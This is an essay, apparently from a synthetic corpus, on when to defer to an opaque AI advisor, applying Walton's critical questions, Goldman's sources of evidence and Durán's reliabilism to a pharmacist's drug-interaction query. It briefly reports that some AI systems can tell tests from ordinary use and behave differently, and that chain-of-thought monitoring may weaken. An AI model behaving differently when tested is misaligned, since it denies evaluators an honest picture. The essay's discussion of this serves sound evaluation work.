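# Critical Questions for Deferring to an AI Advisor Whose Reasoning Cannot Be Inspected

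## The six questions for expert opinion, and what makes an AI advisor opaque

An argument from expert opinion concludes that a claim is probably true because an expert in the field says so. Most people reason this way about nearly everything they have not studied, as when patients accept a diagnosis or jurors accept forensic evidence. Logic textbooks long classed this as a fallacy, the appeal to authority. Argumentation theorists, who study how people reason and argue in ordinary settings, now take a milder view, strongly influenced by the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton. He held that such arguments are often reasonable, provided that the person relying on one is ready to ask a standard set of "critical questions" about the expert and to drop the conclusion if the answers are unfavorable.

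People now ask AI systems many of the questions they used to ask experts, and they often defer to the system, meaning they act on its answer because the system gave it, without settling the matter for themselves. A doctor or an engineer can usually explain how they reached a view, and a colleague can check the explanation. An AI system may give no explanation, or one that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Whether a critical question can still be answered then depends on the question and on what is hidden.

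Suppose a hospital pharmacist has a prescription for a patient who already takes another drug, and she asks an AI advisor whether the two are safe together. The advisor answers "safe". She must now release the drug or hold it back. She asked because she did not know, so she cannot simply compare the answer with her own opinion, and she cannot see how the system arrived at it.

### Walton's scheme and its questions

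Walton's term for a common pattern of reasoning is an argumentation scheme. The one for expert opinion has two premises and a conclusion:

- E is an expert in domain S, and S contains the proposition A.
- E asserts A.
- So A may plausibly be taken as true.

In the pharmacist's case, E is the AI advisor, S is drug interactions, and A is the claim that these two drugs are safe together. The wording of the scheme has changed over the years. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, traces it from a 1989 version, which had a separate premise that A lies within the expert's domain, to a 2008 version, which concludes without qualification that A is true. Walton (2007), in *Visualization tools, argumentation schemes and expert opinion evidence in law*, uses the more careful "plausibly". That wording is better because Walton treats the scheme as resting on the generalization that what experts assert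 in their own field is generally right but sometimes wrong.

Six critical questions go with the scheme, in wording that Walton settled in 1997.

1. Expertise: "How credible is E as an expert source?" The pharmacist wants to know how good the system is at questions like hers, and the answer is a matter of degree.
2. Field: "Is E an expert in the field that A is in?" A system may do well on general medicine and badly on drugs that doctors rarely combine.
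3. Opinion: "What did E assert that implies A?" Perhaps the full answer was "safe at the usual dose", and somebody dropped the last four words when passing it on.
4. Trustworthiness: "Is E personally reliable as a source?" With a human witness this concerns honesty and objectivity. A person can know a subject thoroughly and still mislead.
5. Consistency: "Is A consistent with what other experts assert?" The pharmacist might turn to a colleague, a reference work or another AI system.
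6. Backup evidence: "Is E's assertion based on evidence?" For two drugs that could mean trials, case reports or a known mechanism in the body.

The trustworthiness question has three sub-questions: "Is E biased?", "Is E honest?" and "Is E conscientious?", where "conscientious" means taking proper care. Godden and Walton (2006) put these under trustworthiness, while Walton's 2014 article puts them under expertise. The earlier placement makes more sense, because an advisor with something to gain from one answer may still be perfectly competent.

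Godden and Walton also list sub-questions for the other five questions, and these show how closely the list is modelled on human careers. The sub-questions on expertise cover the expert's employer, degrees and licences, the testimony of peers, practical experience and publications. An AI advisor has a developer and a version name, but it has never taken an examination to qualify as a pharmacist. The first sub-question on backup evidence is what the expert personally relied on in reaching the opinion, which is the hardest item on the list to answer for an opaque advisor.

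The questions are hard for a layperson to answer even when the expert is human. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) points out that answering them takes "a huge amount of knowledge" about how fields divide up, what credentials are worth, who the other experts are and what counts as support in a technical subject. On the pessimistic reading, laypeople will seldom have enough. The pharmacist is better off than most because she knows the literature on drugs and how people in her profession earn their standing, but much of what she knows about professional standing doesn't help her judge an AI advisor.

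Researchers already apply the critical questions to AI systems, but in cases where the reasoning can be read. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a protocol in which a judge decides which of thirteen Walton schemes, including expert opinion, a piece of moral reasoning fits, then rewrites the generic questions to refer to the people and stakes of the case. *TRACE* (2026), a schema for auditing what AI agents commit themselves to, describes Walton's catalogue as "pre-packaged cross-examination": the evaluator doesn't have to invent objections, only find the right list and record which questions were answered and which were dodged. The pharmacist can't question the advisor's reasoning this way because she sees only its one-word answer. The argument she examines is her own, with the system in the place of E: the advisor says "safe", so the drugs are probably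 safe.

### How a question can defeat an argument

Reasoning is defeasible when we can accept it for now but may have to withdraw it if new information comes in. A valid proof in geometry is not defeasible, because it stays valid no matter what premises we add.

Walton quotes an example from the philosopher John Pollock in which an object looks red to an observer. That is a reason to believe that it is red. The observer then learns that a red light is shining on it. Red light can make things look red when they are not, so the object's appearance no longer supports the belief. The object may still be red, though, since red things also look red in red light. Pollock called information like the fact about the light an undercutting defeater, or undercutter, which undermines the link between a reason and its conclusion. A rebutting defeater, or rebutter, is a reason to think the conclusion is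 false, such as a chemical analysis that found only blue pigment.

Suppose the pharmacist learns that the advisor's software had matched one of her two drug names to a different product. This undercuts the advisor's answer of "safe". The two drugs may still be harmless together, but she has lost her reason for thinking so and is back where she was before she asked. A report that the combination had injured a patient would be a rebutter, because it would give her a positive reason to withhold the drug, which she didn't have before she asked.

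Walton works through a real dispute over a marble statue of a youth, which the Getty Museum in California bought in 1985 as ancient Greek work. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that magnesium had leached out of the statue's surface. He concluded that this could happen only over many centuries, so the statue could not be a forgery. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner reproduced this change in a laboratory. Her result removed Margolis's reason for ruling out a forgery, but it didn't show that the statue was forged, and it didn't depend on doubting his competence or honesty. A letter among the statue's papers came nearer to a rebutter, because it was dated 1952 but bore a postcode that did not exist until 1972. The museum's label later read "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

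A critical question works like an undercutter. Under Walton's rule, once someone asks any of the six, the argument defaults, which means its conclusion no longer stands until the question has an adequate answer, even if the premises hold. Godden and Walton are just as strict, and call the argument "defective and unacceptable" in the meantime. A good answer restores the argument provisionally, until the next question, and in Walton's view the argument gets stronger with each question answered. (Who has to supply the answers, and whether the bare question is always enough, is a separate dispute.) So when the pharmacist asks how well the advisor does on drug interactions, "safe" is no longer a ground for releasing the drug until she finds out.

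A defender need not answer every question directly. Writing about expert witnesses in American courts, Godden and Walton also allow a defender to show that a question has no bearing on this kind of expertise, or that it matters little compared with the other answers. The first of these replies is useful for AI. A licence is a sign of competence, for example, and a defender can fairly say that a machine may show its competence in other ways. But the reply is easy to abuse, because a vendor who may dismiss any awkward question as irrelevant can defend any product. Anyone who gives it should therefore offer another way to check what the question was meant to test.

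The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that an expert's say-so gives weak support at best, citing evidence that experts do only slightly better than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi reduced the scheme to a single premise and left out everything the critical questions would catch. That is a fair point about the scheme, but it does not refute the evidence. If the experts in some field do barely better than chance, their word is worth little even when they are honest and unbiased. A listener needs to know how often experts in that field are right, and she cannot learn this from the form of the argument.

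### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Walton begins with one expert and asks what might be wrong. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman began with two who contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice, who has no opinion on the subject that she would trust, can be justified in believing one of them over the other. He lists five places where she might look:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
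- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including formal credentials
- signs of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman did not mean the list to be complete, and he adds warnings, such as that agreement may be worth little if the others merely repeat a guru. Much of the list overlaps with Walton's six questions, but it has no equivalent of the opinion question, because Goldman's set-up takes what each expert claims as given. It also lists track record separately, whereas Walton has only a sub-question about experience. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* reads Goldman as regarding track record as the most reliable of the five sources. This difference in emphasis matters a good deal for an advisor without a diploma or a reputation among colleagues.

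Goldman also distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In the direct way, the listener accepts the premises and sees for herself that they support the conclusion. In the indirect way, she cannot judge the premises, but the expert's handling of the dispute gives her reason to think the expert knows the subject. Goldman's general idea is that a novice may lack the expert's reasons (R) but have her own reasons (R*) for believing that the expert has good ones. He compares her to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is.

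The pharmacist is looking for R*, and some of the signs Goldman mentions will not help her. He suggests that quick, smooth replies to objections may indicate mastery of a subject, but calls this sign problematic because a well-coached witness can produce them too. A language model produces such replies on nearly any subject, whether its answer is right or wrong, so they are almost no evidence of mastery. The counterpart of the eyesight test looks far more promising, because that test only requires the witness to look at the chart.

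*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad options when experts conflict, which are to assess the issue oneself or to assess the reliability of those who testify. It challenges Goldman and his successors for relying on the second. The challenge has some force for a member of the public choosing between two professors. The pharmacist has less choice, because to the extent that she can work out the interaction herself she is no longer deferring, and for the rest she can only assess the advisor's reliability.

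### What "opaque" means

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, divide this knowledge into having access to the steps and being able to survey them, which means checking them in a finite time. Someone with a printout of every operation a computer performed in an hour has access to all the steps, but no human being could survey them.

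On this definition, calling an AI system opaque is incomplete unless we say to whom and when. Three cases arise with AI advisors, and people often confuse them.

In the simplest case, the user sees only an answer. The pharmacist's screen shows "safe" but none of the steps behind it. This may just be a choice about what to display. The vendor may have a log of the documents the system retrieved, or pages of written working, that it could show her.

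In other cases, the user can see reasoning but cannot confirm that it produced the answer. Many current models write out their working before they answer, in what developers call a chain of thought. Suppose the pharmacist reads there that the two drugs leave the body by different routes and so do not interfere. The pharmacology may be sound, but she cannot tell whether it is why the system answered "safe". Developers expect written reasoning to reveal less in future. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from two admittedly imperfect measures, that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

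Opacity is deepest when even the developer cannot read the process. The developer holds the parameters, the billions of numbers set by training, and can record all the activity inside the system while it produces the word "safe". In Durán and Formanek's terms, the developer has complete access but cannot survey the process. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes that when a model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses some words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, opens *An Alien Mind* (2026) with a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand".

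Some researchers have spent years trying to change this. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand fully the mechanisms inside the company's models. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has shifted its priorities substantially towards work that can help with safety within about eighteen months. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier, away from what they call "ambitious reverse-engineering". Both teams still study what happens inside models. Lindsey describes methods that inspect a model's activity directly, and wants more of them in use, so the opacity is partial and could shrink. But a tool that can flag a worrying pattern in a model's activity still falls far short of explaining how the system got from two drug names to "safe".

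From here on, "opaque advisor" means a system of this last sort, whose process not even the developer can read through. The pharmacist sees the answer and, if she asks, the stated reasons, but nobody can confirm for her that those reasons are the actual basis, meaning whatever produced the answer. She has no access to the system's internals (its parameters and the activity inside it). She can still choose what to ask, record the responses, and compare them with other sources and later events. Durán and Formanek reach the same position on simulations, arguing that since inspecting the process cannot establish that it is reliable, procedures outside the process have to.

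## Choosing between questioning the AI as an expert and testing it as an instrument

Some of Walton's questions make literal sense only for a source that has beliefs and could misreport them. The pharmacist might ask whether a colleague is honest, but she has never thought to ask that about the thermometer in her vaccine refrigerator, which she relies on every day and probably couldn't explain. The AI advisor answers in sentences, as a colleague does, but like the thermometer it is a product that a company built and sells. She therefore needs some view of what kind of source the advisor is before she asks it those questions.

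### Whether an AI can be an authority

Philosophers usually define an epistemic authority as someone who knows or understands much more about a subject than the person consulting them. Knowledge requires belief, and it is doubtful that AI systems believe anything, so this definition seems to rule them out. Yet people deal with language models much as novices deal with authorities. The philosopher Rico Hauswald, who took up the puzzle in 2025, saw three ways out: deny that the models are authorities, credit them with beliefs after all, or change the definition. As Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, recounts, Hauswald changed the definition. To defer to a model, on the new account, is to treat its outputs as signs that certain claims are true, strong enough signs to settle what one believes. The outputs are suitable for this if they bear a reliable relation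 to the truth. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, likewise holds that some AI systems count as authorities because they are demonstrably reliable and in a better position than the people who consult them. (Whether their outputs should replace the user's own reasons is a separate question, and Lange finds that the usual objections to replacement apply to AI with extra force.)

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition makes a tree's rings an authority on its age. This is a fair complaint about the word, though counting the rings is enough for someone who only wants to know the tree's age. But if anything reliable is an authority, as the new definition implies, calling the advisor one no longer tells the pharmacist whether to question it like a colleague or test it like an instrument.

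Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that laypeople defer to human experts because of the experts' training and standing rather than out of faith in their goodness. The experts have investigated a field systematically and at length, and institutions certify people who have done so and strike off those who fall short. Neither feature is essentially human, so an AI system could in principle have both, although Ross admits that nobody yet knows which ways of certifying AI will prove trustworthy.

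Mizrahi argues that language models are "bullshit machines", which produce talk without regard for truth, so their outputs are not reliable signs of anything. This inference is weak, because a thermometer has no regard for truth either and can still be reliable. Hauswald questions the inference in his reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" Mizrahi also argues that a model cannot take responsibility for its output, which is harder to dismiss.

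Another objection is that AI systems are not experts, however accurate their predictions. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue this in *Experts or Authorities?* using virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual qualities of the knower. On their account, an expert must stand in a certain relation to understanding and exercise intellectual abilities, and AI systems do neither. However, they think a person who successfully uses such a system can form a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be both expert and authority. According to the University of Zurich's notice of the article, in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, AI systems on their own can have a "weak authority in certain contexts".

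Claims about what AI systems can't do tend to become outdated quickly, and this one dates from 2024. But understanding matters to the pharmacist in practice, because a colleague who understands why two drugs interact can usually tell that a patient with failing kidneys is a special case. She can ask the advisor about such patients and check its answers to find out whether it can do the same, without deciding whether it understands anything.

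### Koskinen's argument from trust

The most careful case against treating opaque AI as just another source centers on responsibility. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) argues roughly as follows.

1. Scientists now work collectively, and they depend on colleagues' results that they lack the expertise to check.
2. They can manage this dependence only through trust, which they support with controls such as peer review and careful records.
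3. Trust is more than reliance, because a person we trust can betray us, while a thing we merely rely on can only disappoint us. So only agents who can answer for their actions are fit to be trusted.
4. A scientist may rely on an instrument that she does not understand, provided that someone she can trust does understand it and takes responsibility for it.
5. With many AI systems nobody is in that position. The system is not an agent of the right sort, and even its developers cannot fully grasp how it reaches its results.
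6. Scientists who use such a system therefore rely on it blindly, and the network of trust has a hole in it.

Koskinen concludes that current theories of scientific knowledge cannot account for what scientists are doing with AI, but does not conclude that they should stop. The argument applies fairly well to a hospital. When the pharmacist relies on her thermometer, she is trusting the engineers who designed it, much as people who cross a bridge trust its builders.

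The fourth premise looks the most open to challenge, because it asks the same person to understand the instrument and to take responsibility for it. Someone can take responsibility for an instrument without understanding how it works. Manufacturers sold aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971, and in that time doctors could still take responsibility for prescribing it because they knew what it did to patients. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) states that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This condition does not require understanding, so a hospital that had tested the advisor thoroughly could meet it without being able to inspect the advisor's internals.

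However, someone who takes responsibility based on tests can answer only for what the tests covered. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, garishly colored patch. When they printed it and placed it in a scene, image classifiers labeled the scene a toaster, regardless of the lighting, the camera angle or what else was in view. It is not entirely clear why the patch works so well. Ordinary accuracy tests on photographs would never have revealed the weakness, but a developer who understood the classifier completely might have predicted it.

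Koskinen's argument also applies to the hybrid that Ferrario and his co-authors propose. Koskinen considers several theories on which a person and a device form a single agent or a single thinking system. Some require the person to monitor how the device works, which she can't do with an opaque system. Andy Clark's version drops this requirement, but then the person answers for a process she does not oversee.

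Two replies from 2026 reject the choice between expert and instrument. In one of them, *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) respond to a critic of the comparison between AI and experts. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and that a single system may be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert".

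Bell's proposal is easier to apply. Bell suggests that we reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, and apply a conclusion about the human to the system when three conditions hold. The human and the system must share some observable features, those features must be what makes the conclusion true of the human, and no known difference between the two may stop the features from supporting the same conclusion about the system. Track record easily meets all three conditions. Experts and AI systems both have one, a good record is part of what makes an expert worth deferring to, and it is hard to see why lacking beliefs would change this. Sincerity fails the first condition because Bell finds nothing in AI systems that corresponds to it. Bell accepts that the method is little help with questions about a system's internal makeup, such as how a given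 kind of training affects its answers. But it lets the pharmacist judge each of Walton's questions separately instead of accepting or rejecting the whole list.

### Durán's computational reliabilism

The instrument view needs its own account of when someone may believe an output. Durán and Formanek argued that procedures outside a simulation can justify believing its results, and Durán has since extended the idea to algorithms in general, including machine learning. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) contrasts two definitions.

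On the internal definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did reach it that way. On the external definition, which Durán calls computational reliabilism, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. An algorithm is reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time and people specified, coded and maintained it with the help of what Durán calls reliability indicators.

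Nobody can meet the internal definition for an opaque advisor, since even the developer cannot trace how it gets from two drug names to "safe". The external definition can be met, but alone it is of little use to the pharmacist, because an advisor can be reliable without her having any way to know it. She can, however, obtain the indicators, which Durán sorts into three types.

- Technical performance covers error rates, testing against real data, and the history of similar software. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses, is his example of indicators that pointed the wrong way.
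- Computer-based scientific practice covers how well the algorithm embodies the relevant science, including whether people who know the subject helped to build it and whether its categories make sense.
- The social construction of reliability covers what happens when other people get hold of the algorithm: debate, attempts to replicate its results, and acceptance or rejection by scientists and the public.

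According to Durán, we have good reason to believe what a microscope shows in much the same way. Its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and a community of trained people can accept or reject what the users report.

The second type is needed because a system can score well on the first and still not deserve to be believed. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built a neural network to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. Of their more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted. The network scored 0.9540 on a standard measure, which Durán reads as being right about 95% of the time. Strictly, the score means that the network will rank a random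 "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, no better than chance. The original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets rather than just memorizing the photographs.

That is still no reason to believe that a particular man is a criminal because of his face. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social circumstances, and the network had no information about any of them. Its score measured agreement with the labels, and some of the people labeled "criminal" were only wanted. A vendor of drug advice could innocently make the same mistake. Suppose its test set marks a pair of drugs "safe" whenever nobody has reported harm. An advisor that agrees with the test set 95% of the time has learned to predict whether anyone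 has reported harm, and drugs that doctors rarely combine will have few reports whether or not they are safe together.

Durán also uses the case against the internal definition. He argues that Wu and Zhang could trace which functions in the network produced a verdict, but that citing those functions to justify the verdict would be circular. This seems right, though he concedes in a note that a defender of transparency could reply that looking inside might show the network had ignored everything scientifically relevant. Inspection could then undermine an output even if it could never justify one, and the pharmacist loses that safeguard with an opaque advisor.

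His account has gaps of its own. He says openly that he has no complete answer to how the indicators should be weighed or what to do when they conflict. And reliability may be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States by Durán's account, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment. (The local doctors could have been the ones in error, but a hospital would want to know before buying.)

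Duede, writing on deep learning in science, is more skeptical about records. He argues that neither the general success of such models nor a particular model's past performance, even on new data, can justify belief in its reliability. The argument has some force, because the physics of the thermometer's sensor explains why it should be as accurate tomorrow as it was yesterday, and the pharmacist has no such explanation for the advisor. But it is too strong as a rule for practice, since doctors following it would have had to ignore what they had seen aspirin do before anyone knew how it worked. A more modest lesson is that a record supports the next answer only so far as the next question resembles the earlier ones and nobody has changed the system in between.

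### Whether this holds AI to a double standard

Like an opaque AI, a doctor reasons in ways that a patient can't follow without something like a medical education, and Koskinen notes that researchers are not fully aware of their own background assumptions. If people rightly defer to doctors anyway, it may seem unfair to ask more of a machine. Ross describes a dispute about this. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that proposed rules would demand more transparency of AI than of people, and more than is necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a higher standard for AI is appropriate. Ross thinks both sides picked the wrong comparison, because we expect ordinary people to explain their decisions in terms that most others can follow but don't expect this of specialists, and an opaque AI may be more like a specialist.

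Ross adapts from the philosopher John Hardwig three conditions that must hold before we accept opacity where the stakes are high: neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale intended for the AI, no transparent model could practically do it, and nobody can explain the AI satisfactorily in the time available. If the pharmacist's two drugs are a common pair, a published interaction table will probably list them and cite the studies. The second condition, or something very close to it, then fails, and by Ross's test she should use the table. The conditions are easier to meet for an unusual combination, but the advisor is also likely to have the least track record there.

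A doctor's reasoning is opaque to the patient but not to other doctors, who can question it and sometimes overrule it. Nobody can examine the AI advisor's reasoning in this way. Medical licensing also has a long history in which people could see whether licensed doctors did better than quacks. Ross suggests that for AI we might measure time in training epochs, or complete passes through the training data, since a system may have gone through a great many in a few years. This isn't convincing, because an epoch is more like a student rereading the textbook than like a year of practice in which other people see the results.

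People also know roughly which human skills go together. A pharmacist who can handle a difficult drug interaction can handle an easy one, and a radiologist won't mistake a chest X-ray for a picture of something else because there is a sticker in the corner. AI systems can do very well on one task and fail on a closely related one, so a few good answers from an AI justify less confidence in its other answers than they would from a person.

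But an AI system is far easier to test than a doctor. A hospital can put thousands of questions to the same version of the advisor and repeat them with small changes before any patient is involved, which no doctor would sit through. The double-standard objection rightly counts against banning every use of a system that cannot explain itself, since we don't apply that rule to specialists. It doesn't rule out requiring more testing of an AI than of a doctor, however, because the testing is easier to do and has to make up for the colleagues and licensing boards that the advisor lacks.

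### Which of the six questions suit an instrument

The pharmacist can start by treating the advisor as only an instrument, since this requires the fewest assumptions about it. Most of Walton's questions still apply, though some need rewording.

| Walton's question | Does it survive? | What to ask of an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Yes, without the degrees and licenses | How often is the system right about drug interactions? |
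| Field | Yes | Did anyone test it on drugs and patients like these? |
| Opinion | Yes | What exactly was on the screen, and what had the user typed in? |
| Trustworthiness | In part | Do its errors lean towards "safe"? Who tested it, and what did they stand to gain? |
| Consistency | Yes | Do sources that are unlikely to share its faults agree? |
| Backup evidence | Not as a question about the advisor's reasons | What other evidence is there about these two drugs? |

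A good thermometer comes with a stated range and margin of error, and the pharmacist should want the same from the advisor. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) say that reliance on a system is justified only if the system makes its limits clear when someone is about to rely on it. They treat this as separate from accuracy, because a system can be right and still overstate how certain the answer is.

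If the advisor is treated as an instrument, the trustworthiness question splits into separate questions about bias, care and honesty. The bias question still applies, since a scale that always reads high is biased. The care question becomes one about maintenance, such as who updates the advisor when researchers discover a new drug interaction. The honesty question applies to the people who built, tested and sold the system. But some AI systems, unlike a thermometer, can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently. If the advisor is one of them, the pharmacist has to ask something very like the honesty question about the system itself, whether or not it can lie.

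The question about backup evidence changes the most. An instrument has no reasons for its readings, so it makes no sense to ask what it relied on. The advisor will still produce reasons if she asks, but on the instrument view these are more output, which she can check like any other. If one of the reasons is that the two drugs leave the body by different routes, she can look that up, and if it is true, she has some evidence about the drugs that doesn't depend on the advisor.

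## Establishing which system said what, and whether it was tested on that subject

When a colleague tells the pharmacist that two drugs are safe together, she can answer Walton's opinion question (what exactly did the expert assert?) and his field question (is this the expert's subject?) in about a minute. She knows who is speaking and what he specializes in, and she can ask him to repeat what he said. Both questions are harder to answer for the AI advisor, because one product name may cover several different systems within a year, its answer may depend on how she words the question, and a general-purpose model has no declared specialism.

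### Fixing the source

The model is only part of what produces an answer. A vendor or developer usually places hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of what the user types. The model may also have tools, such as web search or a drug database, and its settings control, among other things, how long it reasons before answering.

Hidden instructions can reverse an answer. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, compared the same models under a default system prompt and an authoritarian one, and most switched from disagreeing to agreeing. Nobody would write such a blunt instruction for a hospital, but "keep answers short" might be enough to reduce "safe at the usual dose" to "safe".

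The software around a model also affects its results. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a puzzle test with the test operator's standard software, but 99.9% with an adapter for the provider. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with ChatGPT-4o in which a simulated user drifted into delusion. They used both the ordinary chat website and the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. Harmful behavior was nearly twice as intense through the API, and the model referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and reversed. A hospital therefore can't rely on results from the website to judge a product that uses the API, or on results from the API to judge the website.

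Even the amount of reasoning a model does before answering can change a test's result. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then looked for changes in its wider behavior, such as compliance with harmful requests. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. If a vendor turns reasoning down to save money, earlier test results may not apply to the system it sells.

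The pharmacist should at least save the product and version name, the date and time, any settings she can see, and the full text of what she typed and what came back. She can't control every setting. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), for example, cites Google's notice that its models from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward ignore the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the choice of words is.

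### Why a record does not pass to the next version

Kaplan points out that providers update models under unchanged names. When Kirgis and colleagues tested one API model name twice, two months apart, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior had reversed. OpenAI could point that name at newer versions. Even a dated name, which ought to be safer, may not prevent such changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a dated version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in May 2026 and none in any of eight repeats in June. The paper infers a silent update. A change in the software that runs the model might also explain the result, but either way the May findings no longer held in June.

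An update announced as an improvement can also break answers that used to be right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study these "negative flips" and define their rate as the probability that the new version is wrong given that the old one was right. Suppose the old advisor answered 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 930. If the negative flip rate is 4%, the new advisor gets 36 questions wrong for which the hospital had checked the old answers and found them correct, and the higher total doesn't show this. In the small open models that Sheng and Lu tested, flips weren't limited to questions the old version had been unsure about, and no single warning sign predicted them across tasks. The signs they tried also require access to the model's internals, so an outside user has to ask the questions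 again to find the flips.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on how strictly their cancer-treatment decisions agreed with guidelines. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of five types of question, falling from 32.2% to 21.3% on one of them. It did better on the other two, where the older model had almost never agreed with the guidelines. It also made unsafe or premature recommendations on 20.9% of items, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven more cautious models.

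Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) followed 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions. It flagged 19.0% of the conversations with the older model as risky, compared with 27.8% of those with the newer one. The later conversations may have concerned harder problems, so the article claims only that risk did not decline with the upgrades.

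The practical remedy is a fixed set of questions, which the hospital asks again after every announced update and at intervals in between. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends this, along with locking the product to one version where the provider allows it. *RADE* (2026) supplies a simple measure of change, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes:

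D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a human. With g defined this way, D misses a change from "safe" to "not safe", because both are answers. The pharmacist should define g as the verdict instead.

She also needs to know how large D would be if nothing had changed. Kaplan's method begins by comparing a model with itself, and he cites a study in which 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave conflicting answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. If the advisor gives conflicting answers to 5% of questions repeated in one afternoon, a 6% difference between March and April is not a sign of an update, but a 20% difference would be.

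### Fixing the claim

Once she knows which system she is dealing with, the pharmacist can find out what it asserts.

1. Ask in neutral wording. "Is there a clinically important interaction between A and B?" is better than "A and B are fine together, aren't they?", since models tend to agree with the user.
2. Repeat the question word for word, each time in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
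3. Rephrase it. She can use brand names instead of generic ones, or name the drugs in the other order.
4. If the question offers options, reverse them.
5. Keep every answer in full, and count how often the verdict or its conditions change.

Recent models give fairly stable answers when questions are repeated or reworded, or when their options are reordered. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked the two models questions about H5N1 bird flu in five wordings, running each 30 times, and found that the central meaning stayed the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about whom or what to protect first and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. In *AuAu*, reversing the order of the options moved the average answer by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1.

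Older models were much more sensitive to how a question was written. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, including a 45-point gap between the best and worst wording for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), which also tested mostly older models, cites a report that small spelling errors in drug names can lead to missed interactions, but also cites work in which GPT-4 coped well with misspellings in general. Since the evidence conflicts, a pharmacist asking about a hard-to-spell drug should test the misspelling on the system herself.

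The newer results are reassuring about averages, but averages can hide changes in single answers. If a paraphrase changes ten answers from "safe" to "not safe" and another ten from "not safe" to "safe", the average stays the same. Two long answers can also share a central meaning even though only one includes the qualifier "at the usual dose".

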